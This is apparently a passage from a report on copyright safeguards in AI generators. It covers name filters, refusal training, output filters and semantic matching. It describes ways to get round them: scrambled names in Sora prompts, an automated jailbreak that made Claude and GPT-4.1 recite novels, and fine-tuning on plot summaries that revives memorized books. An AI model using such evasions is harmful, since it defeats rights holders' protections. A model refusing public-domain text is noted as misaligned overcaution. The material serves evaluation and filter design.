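Misspelling a character's name helps a user evade a filter only if the model still produces the character. When He and colleagues changed one letter in each of 50 characters' names, Playground v2.5 produced eight of the characters. When they changed three letters, it produced one. More capable generators can make this evasion easier.

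OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, in late September 2025. Users soon made many videos of well-known cartoon characters, and OpenAI began to block such videos unless the copyright owner had agreed. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that Sora then refused to make a video of the Nintendo game Animal Crossing, but produced an accurate recreation when the reporter scrambled the title. It also refused a request that named the cartoon *American Dad*, but a description of the characters produced what looked and sounded like a clip from the show. A scrambled version of the streamer Hasan Piker's name, with a description of his job, produced a video of a person with similar hair, glasses and voice. These few successes don't show how often such rewording works.

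Warner Bros. Discovery also told OpenAI that characters from *Rick and Morty* were appearing on the service despite the guardrails, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes frustrated users who struggled to generate anything under the new restrictions without a violation error. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, but a name filter can easily block ordinary requests and still miss scrambled ones.

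### Checking the finished song, image or video

A scrambled name disguises only the prompt. If the resulting video shows the original character, a filter that examines the video can recognize the character however the user asked for it. Similarly, a filter that examines the audio can recognize a song's original melody even when the lyrics are sound-alikes. Output checks lack this advantage when a language model disguises the answer itself.

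Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, built a check of this kind for 50 characters and other subjects, with five reference images of each:

1. Convert each reference image into an embedding that represents its appearance.
2. Do the same for every frame of the video and average the results.
3. Find the reference image with the highest cosine similarity to that average.
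4. If the similarity is at least 0.77, flag the video and show the matching image to a human reviewer.

The filter caught 138 of 139 copies and cleared all 112 other videos, but the test was easy. The researchers made the copies by feeding the reference images into a video generator, so the filter already had the images the copies were based on. They made the harmless videos with a different generator, so the filter may have partly learned to tell the two generators apart. They did not test characters that a model had memorized. Averaging the frames could also hide a character who appears only briefly, and it discards all information about movement, so the filter can't recognize a copied dance.

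Even with no false positives among 112 videos, the true rate could be as high as 2.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag about 26,000 of every million harmless videos.

General AI models can check images without reference pictures, but they were slower and less accurate in these studies. GPT-4V, the checker that He and colleagues used, agreed with the majority of human judges on 82.5% of 200 images. It took 3.8 seconds to check each image, while Playground took 5.1 seconds to generate one. At that speed, checking all 240 frames of a ten-second video at 24 frames per second would take about 15 minutes, and checking one frame per second of video would take 38 seconds.

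Hoag and colleagues tested 14 openly available checkers on 14,809 images. The best was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "no". Current models may do better, but the company still has to pay to generate each image or video before a checker can reject it.

Platforms such as YouTube already search for music using acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a recording's sound. A generated song is a new recording, so it may not match the original recording's fingerprint even if the melody is the same. A filter for generated music should therefore compare melodies after adjusting for key and tempo, much as a text filter adjusts for capitals and spaces. Sony is developing tools to find AI-generated audio that resembles its recordings, according to zinstrel's *Prepare Now for the Post-Suno Era*.

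Roh and colleagues recommend fingerprinting the finished audio but did not test it. They tested a prompt check for lyrics that sound similar but have a different meaning, and it did not reliably identify them. A melody check would avoid that problem but would need its own threshold, because many unrelated songs share chord progressions and short melodic phrases. It would also recognize only the songs in its database, so independent musicians would have to get their work included to be protected.

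## Testing models that are trained to refuse

The checks on lyrics and character names in music and image generators can be separate programs, which a company can add or remove without changing the model. Refusal training changes the model itself. When asked for a chapter of a novel, a chatbot with this training may apologize or offer to summarize it, even though the chapter is still in its weights.

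### What refusal training changes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of requests and good answers. Some of these examples pair a request for protected text with a polite refusal. The model learns that an answer to such a request is most likely to start with the opening words of a refusal.

Suppose *Pride and Prejudice* were still in copyright and a user asked for its first chapter. Before refusal training, the most likely first word of the answer might be "It", from Austen's opening sentence. Afterwards it might be "I", from "I can't". But if an answer begins "It is a truth universally", the most likely next word is probably still "acknowledged", because few refusal training examples would have covered the middle of a recitation. This would help explain why some models refuse at first but can recite thousands of words once they have started.

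Changes of form can defeat refusal training as well as string matching, but with refusal training the form of the request is what matters. The request may use strange spelling or look like an ordinary creative-writing task.

Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and then fulfilled an identical one a few minutes later. Even if a model refuses 99% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, so a tester should try each request more than once.

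### Telling a refusal from a filter

The way an answer fails usually gives some indication of the cause:

| What the tester sees | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| A sentence declining the request, often with an offer to summarize | Refusal training |
| The same message every time, almost at once | A check on the prompt |
| An answer that stops in the middle, or an empty one with a code such as RECITATION | An output filter |
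| A new scene with the right characters and plot | The model doesn't remember the text, or its training favours original writing |
| A server error | A technical fault, so the tester should try again |

These signs aren't conclusive, because a company can program a filter to display a polite apology. Two further tests help. The first is to ask for a chapter of a novel published after the model's training ended. The model can't recite it, so if it declines on copyright grounds, something is reacting to the request and not to copied text. The second is to supply a passage and ask the model to correct its punctuation. If the system blocks the corrected passage, an output filter is the likelier cause, since the request itself was harmless. (A filter that ignores text supplied by the user would pass this test.)

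Ahmed and colleagues saw several of these failures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about recitation, which suggests a filter. xAI's Grok 3 recited part of *1984* but declined the 24th request for more and offered to "continue the narrative in a way that respects the source material". Some other Grok runs ended with a server error.

To detect refusals automatically, the researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to". These phrases also appear in novels. *Frankenstein*, for example, contains the line "I cannot describe to you my sensations". A tester who uses such a search should read the answers it flags, because it might count a successful recitation as a refusal.

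### Four commercial models and one famous book

In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published the best-known test of commercial safeguards against reciting books, which they had run between mid-August and mid-September 2025. In the first phase, they gave a model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer was close enough to the real text, they repeatedly asked for more in the second phase, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or wrote something like "THE END", or when they reached a preset number of requests. They then joined the answers and calculated nv-recall, the share of the book that came out in long, nearly exact passages.

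Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain instruction. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-4.1, the researchers used an automated jailbreak that submits randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Attempts needed with the jailbreak | nv-recall | Longest passage | Cost of the second phase |
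|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not used | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Not used | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly lower shares for the same book: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. In both sets of figures, three of the four models reproduced most of the novel.

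GPT-4.1's low score reflects its refusals at least as much as its memory. It produced about 3,200 words of the novel and then refused to go beyond the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text from several books when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated any request that GPT-4.1 refused. This took more effort, and they had to supply each chapter's first sentence.

The same safeguard can also behave differently across versions of a product. In an early experiment with ChatGPT's website, the researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, but they couldn't reliably do so through OpenAI's developer interface. A company that tests only the developer interface could therefore miss leaks that ordinary users would see.

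Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they chose different settings for each one. For example, they limited Claude to shorter answers after longer ones had led to refusals. They also mostly report the run that extracted the most text. The Gemini run in the table cost $2.44, but all the second-phase runs on that book, including those used to find good settings, cost about $171 in total.

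### Results for other books

The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a lot of them. None of the four commercial models got through the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. The appendix lists 45 second-phase runs on the other 12 books, and in 34 of them nv-recall was 10% or less. Claude accounts for eight of the 11 higher scores. These five books show how much the results varied:

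| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

A low score can mean that the model never memorized the book, that a safeguard stopped it, or that it drifted from the original text into its own version. The results for *Frankenstein* suggest that the first explanation is often wrong. Three of the four models scored below 3% on the novel, even though all four probably saw it many times in training, since it has been in the public domain for well over a century and many websites carry the full text.

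According to the researchers, GPT-4.1 always refused eventually, which would include its run on *Frankenstein*. If the model did refuse, and the search didn't mistake a phrase from the novel for a refusal, this was a false positive, because the novel is in the public domain. Testers can look for such errors by using the same prompt to request a chapter of Austen and a chapter by a living author, then comparing how often the model refuses each.

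Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before making them public. The first three acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, though the researchers don't say their report was the reason. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

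### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some companies sell this as a service, so a customer can adapt a model to a particular job without receiving its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) showed that fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorized books again.

They chose a job that a company selling a writing assistant might plausibly want done, turning plot summaries into prose:

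1. Cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each excerpt, about half as long as the original.
3. Fine-tune a model to turn each summary back into the excerpt.
4. Give the fine-tuned model summaries of books that were not among the fine-tuning examples, and collect 100 answers to each.
5. Search the answers for runs of words from anywhere in the book, leaving out phrases that were already in the summary.

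Each prompt for the test books contained a summary, a word count and the author's name, but no passages from the book, so it doesn't look like a request to recite anything.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, on 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, they used only the works of the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. They measured bmc@5, the share of a book's words that fall inside a matching run of at least five words in any answer:

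| What the researchers compared | Average bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, 81 books | 7.4% |
| Models fine-tuned on the same author's other works, 30 books | 35.2% |
| Models fine-tuned on Murakami, 51 books by other authors | 48.5% |
| Control: fine-tuned models' answers compared with an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Control: two unrelated books compared with each other | 0.9% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced a matching run of more than 26 words. Afterwards it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, although its fine-tuning examples came only from Murakami. The models did better in the Murakami test than when they had trained on the same author, but the two tests used different books, so this doesn't show that Murakami is better training material. The Murakami test included bestsellers such as *Twilight*, and across all 81 books, those with more Goodreads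 ratings tended to have higher coverage.

### How much of the coverage is long copying

Coverage ranged from about 20% for Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* to 92% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, both from GPT-4o. These percentages are not comparable with nv-recall, which ignores any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. In the Murakami test, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so only about 3% of a typical book came out in runs of 50 words or longer.

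The shorter runs are harder to interpret. Someone who writes a scene from a detailed summary will use some of the same phrases as the novelist without having read the novel. The 11.1% control doesn't fully account for this, because it compares answers about one book with the text of a different book. A better control would use summaries of a novel published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models copied more when a summary resembled its excerpt more closely, and found almost no correlation across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs. The summaries are therefore unlikely to have supplied the long passages, but this check doesn't show how many short matches to expect from a book the models haven't memorized.

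The long runs are strong evidence of memorization because chance can't explain them, though they are concentrated in a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

Some of the copied text came from parts of the book that the summary didn't describe. For GPT-4o, 40% of the copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A test that compares each answer only with the requested excerpt would miss these copies. A writer who uses a fine-tuned assistant might miss them too, since their request would give them no reason to expect the copied passage.

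### Does it matter what the model is fine-tuned on?

The fine-tuning examples could have raised the scores by teaching the models to write like Murakami. To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Coverage of each test book was nearly the same as after fine-tuning on Murakami, with a correlation of 0.98.

They then fine-tuned the models on texts that raise no copyright problem and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories, with the same number of examples as for Murakami, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

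The researchers attribute this to the models' original training, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. In their view, fine-tuning on familiar text reactivates recall of other text learned at the same time. This fits the results, but the machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style and quality. Learning to write literary prose of any kind might be enough to make the models recall the memorized novels. Testing more than one book would help separate the two explanations, as would fine-tuning on new novels by human authors, which the models can't have seen.

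Either way, a company can't prevent this kind of extraction just by rejecting fine-tuning data that contains protected books, because the Woolf examples would pass such a check.

### One model before and after its chat training

The most direct evidence that the text stays in the weights comes from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published this model in two versions, a base model that only continues text and a version trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Liu and colleagues measured the same books in both, and again after fine-tuning the second version on Murakami:

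| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0%, with runs of up to 2,680 words |
| After Meta's instruction and safety training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The fine-tuning examples did not include the test books, so the model must have kept that text through Meta's training. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning examples were all in English. (Unlearning methods try to remove the text itself, which this kind of training doesn't do.)

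However, refusals don't account for all of the drop in the second row. The same training teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, which makes it less likely to simply continue a familiar text. In the researchers' published samples, for example, GPT-4o before fine-tuning expanded the summaries without refusing, but it wrote new scenes that followed the plot in its own rather flowery words. A tester who counted only refusals as signs of a working safeguard would take these answers as evidence that the model had never memorized the books.

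A tester can compare the base version of an open model with its chat version. If the base model recites a chapter and the chat model doesn't, the later training is probably suppressing the text. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for commercial models, because companies seldom release the base version.

### Filters after fine-tuning

An output filter is a separate program, so it can keep working after fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Gemini often returned an empty answer with its RECITATION code and the title of the book. Liu and colleagues say that such filters lowered some of Gemini's scores. For *Twilight*, one of the books that triggered the filter, Gemini's coverage was 57%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. Part of that difference could come from what each model had memorized.

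The filter also reacted to *Sapiens*, a popular history of humanity, yet Gemini's coverage of that book was still 85%, including a run of 445 words. Gemini gave 100 answers to each summary, and a passage counts as covered if it gets through the filter in just one of them.

Liu and colleagues infer from the RECITATION messages that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that serves its models. The messages show that Google has some reference data on these books, but a filter could also recognize passages from stored hashes, without keeping readable copies.

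The researchers' own search for the source of the text shows how exact matching can miss copied passages. They took the 50 longest passages extracted from each book and looked for them in two huge collections of web pages. On average, 61% of a book's passages had no exact match, but the share fell to 26% when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. In one case the web page had curly quotation marks where the extracted text had straight ones. Even the looser search missed a passage from *Divergent* that was on one page, because other material interrupted it. The researchers argue that many of the books came from complete copies, and all but one of the 81 are in at least one of two well-known pirated collections. The missing matches are weaker evidence for complete copies than the 61% figure alone would suggest.

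### How far the results apply

These tests took more effort than most users would make. Getting most of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, far more than the price of the book. Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." But Gemini and Grok produced most of the same novel after a plain request, for a few dollars.

Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker. It requires suitable examples and, for a commercial model, the company's permission. The company can inspect the examples, watch what the new model writes and close the account. It has no such control over a model with public weights, which anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune privately. A business may also weaken a model's refusals accidentally by fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even harmless examples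 had this effect. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the memorization tests afterwards instead of relying on the original model's results.

Both studies also concentrate on books that models were likely to have memorized. Their results are good evidence that refusal training can hide a large amount of memorized text, but they don't show how much of an average book a model could reproduce. The three fine-tuned models had usually memorized the same books well, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their scores, so testing several models on the same bestsellers will give similar results.

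Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in these studies. They may refuse more reliably, but they may also have memorized more, since larger models generally do. The old scores don't show which effect is stronger.

### What OpenAI reports about a newer model

OpenAI reports progress on refusals in general for GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. In its safety overview and again in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI says that new training techniques have made Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In the overview, it bases this claim on offline tests and on attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break the safeguards.

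Better resistance to jailbreaks would probably have made the first phase harder for Ahmed and colleagues with GPT-4.1, where some books already took thousands of attempts. It might not help against a plain request that the model doesn't treat as forbidden, which worked on Gemini and Grok. It also doesn't show what happens after a customer fine-tunes the model. An overall jailbreak score covers many kinds of forbidden request, so it can improve while refusals to recite books stay the same.

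A separate public summary of Astra's training content for the EU covers the data but not refusals. In it, OpenAI says that it removes duplicates, reduces personal information and respects websites' opt-out signals. It also considers a US government list of piracy sites when deciding what to exclude.

OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which limits what outsiders can learn by repeating a published attack. If the jailbreak from 2025 fails on Astra, OpenAI may have made the model generally better at refusing, or it may have trained the model against that particular method. To tell these apart, a tester needs requests the developer hasn't seen, along with a plain request for the same passage as a baseline.

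## Building a filter that matches on meaning

Once a model starts reciting memorized text, the output filter is the last chance to stop it. To improve on string matching, a filter has to recognize a passage even when its wording has changed, and do so quickly. GitHub allows its code-matching system only 10 to 20 milliseconds. A chatbot's filter can be slower because the chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, but the company pays to run the filter on every answer.

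The table lists six methods, starting with the one that needs the least compute. The times are rough estimates for a 300-word page and assume the company has already built its index of reference texts.

| Method | Changes it can catch | What it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, then string matching | Capitals, spacing, punctuation, known codes | Regular word changes | About a millisecond |
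| Fuzzy fingerprints | Scattered word changes, reordered paragraphs | Paraphrase, translation, most codes | A few milliseconds |
| Program structure | New names and layout, some added lines | Redesigned code | Milliseconds or more |
| Text embeddings | Synonyms and rephrasing | Most codes, small changes of fact | About 10 milliseconds, plus the search |
| Cross-language retrieval | Translation | Most codes, languages the model handles badly | The same, or seconds if the filter translates the page |
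| AI judge | Most changes that a reader could see through | Sources that the search didn't find, unknown codes | Usually a second or more |

A company can combine these methods, but if it saves money by running the expensive ones only on answers that the cheap ones flag, it will miss translated text. A page of an English novel translated into French would pass the first two checks, so the system would never run the others on it. The embedding step has to run on every answer, unless the system has another trigger, such as a request that names a book.

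### Normalization and fuzzy fingerprints

Normalization adds almost no time. At the speed Ippolito and colleagues measured, the 191 lookups for a 200-token answer take about one millisecond. If the filter also tried to undo codes by testing all 25 alphabet shifts on every answer, it would need about 24 milliseconds more and exceed GitHub's time budget. To avoid this delay, it could test the shifts only on answers that don't look like ordinary language.

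Fuzzy fingerprints tolerate changed words. *RETSim* (2023) describes MinHash as the most widely used algorithm for finding near-duplicates for more than two decades. It works like this:

1. Cut each text into overlapping runs of, for example, three words.
2. Use a hash function to convert every run into a number, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with 100 different hash functions. The 100 numbers are the text's fingerprint.
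4. Count how many of the 100 numbers are the same in both fingerprints.

The share that agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity:

J = distinct runs that occur in both texts ÷ distinct runs that occur in either text

The Austen sentence has 21 three-word runs. Changing "man" and "want" leaves 15 of them intact and creates six new ones, so J is 15/27, or 0.56. For the version with six words blanked out, J is only 0.18. On a long page with every tenth word changed, J is about 0.54. A string-matching filter with n = 10 would find nothing on that page, but a fingerprint filter can catch it if the threshold is low enough. A threshold of 0.8, which some developers use to remove duplicates from training data, would miss it.

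Comparing an answer with every stored fingerprint would take too long. The filter therefore divides each fingerprint into b groups of r numbers, and retrieves only passages that agree with the answer on at least one whole group. The chance of retrieving a passage is:

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 25 groups of four numbers, the filter would have an 89% chance of retrieving the page with every tenth word changed, but only a 0.25% chance of retrieving a passage with a similarity of 0.1.

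Fingerprints work badly when a copied paragraph is part of a long, otherwise original answer, because the new text lowers J. The filter should therefore check the answer in pieces. *RETSim* replaces the hash functions with a small neural network trained to give similar results for texts that differ by typos or changed words. Its developers built it because no earlier neural method had consistently beaten MinHash at this task.

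### Comparing programs by structure

For code, the filter can use methods from plagiarism checkers, such as replacing names with placeholders or comparing grammatical elements. Fingerprints of short pieces of code fit easily into a fast index. Methods that parse the program are harder to use in an editor, because suggestions often stop mid-statement.

Programs can also be structurally similar because they share structure that nobody owns. US courts remove this structure before they compare programs, using what *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes as the "abstraction-filtration-comparison" test. A filter could imitate this by ignoring code that appears in thousands of projects, but it would also need to know where the code first appeared, to distinguish conventional solutions from code that is common because people copied it. The *Quake* function, for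 example, is in a great many projects because it was copied.

### Text embeddings

Passages with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, even when their wording differs. The filter stores an embedding for every passage in the reference texts. It then computes an embedding for each part of an answer and retrieves the reference passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it.

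Some of the best measurements come from a neighbouring problem. AI developers try to keep the questions in benchmarks, or standard tests, out of their training data, because a model that has seen them will score too well. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 260 gigabytes of training data for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They retrieved the closest matches by embedding and had an AI judge confirm which were real. Other methods would have caught very few of the confirmed pairs:

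| Method | Programming-contest problems | Short Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Match of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Code-clone comparison | Not tested | 0.21% |
| Older embedding model for code, threshold 0.8 | Not tested | 0.20% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This comparison favours the newer embedding model, because its search produced all the pairs. The pairs also share a task, but not necessarily any expression. In one pair, two Python functions flatten a nested list, but one keeps a stack of unfinished lists and the other calls itself. Copyright law would probably treat this similarity as a shared idea. A copyright filter built to catch such pairs would block a lot of independently written code.

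Creating the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 AI chips. At that rate, one chip needs about 8 milliseconds for a 300-word page, so this step alone would use much of GitHub's time budget. A smaller model would be faster but probably less accurate. Embedding a library of 100,000 novels with 100,000 words each would take the same eight chips about ten hours.

Storing the embeddings is a bigger expense. If each 100-word passage has an embedding of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the library needs about 820 gigabytes, roughly 16 times as much as the text itself. MinHash fingerprints for the same passages would need about 40 gigabytes. Companies can use shorter embeddings to save space and approximate search to save time, though approximate search sometimes misses the closest passage.

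### Choosing a similarity threshold

No cosine value separates copies from other text. Of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled, 60% to 85% were real duplicates, so a filter that blocked everything above 0.8 would be wrong about the other 15% to 40%. A lower threshold catches more copies but also more text on the same subject. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that an embedding search did not reliably distinguish a rephrased question about US history from other questions on that subject.

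The right threshold also depends on the material. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared questions written by AI agents with three public benchmarks. The loosest threshold flagged 4.3% of the questions against one benchmark but 0.7% against another. At 0.90 or above, the embedding check flagged only one question, a word-for-word copy. It missed a near-duplicate that a comparison of the wording caught, so a company that adds embeddings should keep its string matching.

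A company can choose a threshold by measuring how similar independent works of the same kind are to each other. Two reports of the same football match will be much more similar than two novels.

### Finding translated copies

A filter can look for translated copies by translating each answer into the language of the reference text, or by using an embedding model trained to place translations close together. Translation takes seconds and, as the Austen example showed, may not restore the original phrases. Embeddings avoid both problems, but Yang and colleagues point out that most models embed the same question differently in different languages, and that only models trained on several languages can detect a translation.

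*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on translated benchmark questions did better on the English originals, but conventional detectors missed the contamination.

Since translations have their own copyright, a cross-language filter also needs a record of who owns each version. If a French answer matches the English text of *Pride and Prejudice*, the filter should let it through unless its wording also matches a protected translation. If the original novel is still in copyright, a match with it may be enough to block the answer.

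### An AI judge that reads both texts

Embeddings can find possible sources, and a language model can then compare each one with the answer. Yang and colleagues used this design in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. General safety classifiers usually have no source text to read. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes one such classifier, warns that judging intellectual property may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where accuracy matters.

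Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs of tasks they labelled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It did worse when one task contained the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs among the contest problems and 16.5% among the Python tasks. A copyright judge might similarly miss answers that copy only part of a source.

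The number of candidates to check is another trade-off, because checking more of them finds more sources but also creates more chances for error. The closest match was a real duplicate for only 28.4% of the contest problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches in some part of the training data. If the judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of unrelated candidates and checks five per answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, assuming the errors are independent. Spiesberger and colleagues reduced false alarms by having a stronger model recheck every pair that the first judge accepted.

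Judges can also misread simple sentences. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) found that Llama 3 accepted "The threat that was coming was not from sleeper cells" as a paraphrase of "Sleeper cells were the only threat of any significance", which means the opposite. It rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as paraphrases of each other. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes. Rewording the prompt can help, since at least one version usually gave the right answer, but the company still has to decide which version to trust when the answers differ.

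The judge takes more than 20 milliseconds to reach any decision. A company could run it on each finished section of an answer while the chatbot writes the next, or use it afterward to find accounts that repeatedly obtain copied text.

### Text that may lawfully share meaning

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues called for definitions of memorization that include semantic similarity. They also warned that even their BLEU cut-off, which compares only wording, could cause many false positives if a company used it as a filter. The difficulty is greater for meaning, because people may freely repeat much of what a protected text says. Suppose *Pride and Prejudice* were still in copyright:

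| Output | Wording | Meaning | Probably lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first chapter in full | Same | Same | No |
| The first chapter in French | Different | Same | No |
| "People assume that a rich bachelor wants a wife." | Different | Same as the first sentence | Yes, it is a single idea |
| A two-sentence summary of the plot | Different | Similar | Yes |
| A review that quotes the first sentence | Partly the same | Partly the same | Usually |
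| "Jane Austen published the novel in 1813." | Same as on many web pages | Same as on many web pages | Yes, it is a fact |

A filter that compares one sentence at a time might give the French chapter and the remark about bachelors equally high scores. Over a longer stretch they differ, because the translation follows the source sentence by sentence and is about as long, while the remark matches only one sentence. A filter should therefore measure how many consecutive passages an answer follows, in what order and in how much detail. *CopyBench* (2024) uses a related measure for fiction, the share of a novel's events and characters that recur in a generated story. Most stories scored low and a few scored much higher, so an average would hide the ones that matter most.

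The amount of detail in a summary isn't always enough to decide whether it is acceptable. The New York court's ruling on the *Game of Thrones* summary suggests that a long summary can infringe even when its wording is new. For news, Microsoft's rules also forbid a summary that paraphrases a substantial part of the article or isn't relevant to the user's question. To judge relevance, a filter must process the question as well as the answer.

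Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built a judge called PSALM around EU copyright law. Six of its scores measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, order of scenes and invented world. Four others cover reasons the similarity might be lawful: parody, pastiche (open imitation of a style), quotation, and stock elements such as a wise old mentor. For each score, the judge compares the texts on several narrower points and combines the results using weights the researchers chose by judgment. For quotation, the points include its purpose, whether the answer names the source, and whether the quoted amount is proportionate.

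The researchers tested PSALM on 50 specially written pairs of texts, rating each pair five times. More than four-fifths of the ratings were within 0.1 of the intended score on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest errors were for characters and pastiche. The pairs illustrated clear levels of similarity, so the test doesn't show how PSALM would handle a disputed case. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate the link between PSALM's scores and infringement.

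In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model until it reproduced excerpts from modern translations of old Dutch books almost word for word. PSALM's quotation score then rose from near zero to between a third and a half, because PSALM treated some of the copied text as quotation. The score for stock elements stayed near the middle of the scale before and after training. If a filter subtracted these scores from the similarity scores, it could let through some of the most obvious copies.

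### A failed check on sound and meaning

Combining meaning with another signal doesn't necessarily help. Roh and colleagues expected sound-alike lyrics to have an unusual combination of scores, close to the original in sound but far from it in meaning. They compared three sets of lyrics with protected songs:

| Lyrics | Similar sound | Shared words | Similar meaning (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
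| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Harmless, with a similar theme or content | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Sound-alike | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The sound-alikes scored higher on similarity of meaning than the harmless lyrics, including paraphrases, that the filter was supposed to allow. Though nonsense, they kept the original's sentence structure and many of its small words, which the embedding model weighted heavily. A rule that flagged lyrics for low similarity of meaning would therefore have let them through. Even unrelated lyrics scored 0.54, which is another reason not to read a cosine value as a percentage of shared meaning.

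In this table, the sound score alone separates the groups. But each group had only three samples. In another part of the study, the sound-alike version of "Jingle Bells" scored 0.59 for sound, below the average for harmless lyrics. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably also block songs that merely resemble the original.

### How many innocent chats a filter would flag

Copied text is rare in ordinary use, so even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI's expert, as described earlier, found 24 verbatim copies of news articles in 20 million chats. Suppose a filter catches all 24 and wrongly flags one innocent chat in 10,000. It flags about 2,000 innocent chats, and only 1.2% of its flags are correct. In general:

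share of flags that are correct = c × r ÷ (c × r + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of chats that contain a copy, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of innocent chats that it wrongly flags. With r at 100%, the results are:

| Innocent chats wrongly flagged | False alarms in 20 million chats | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | 0.01% |
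| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 55% |

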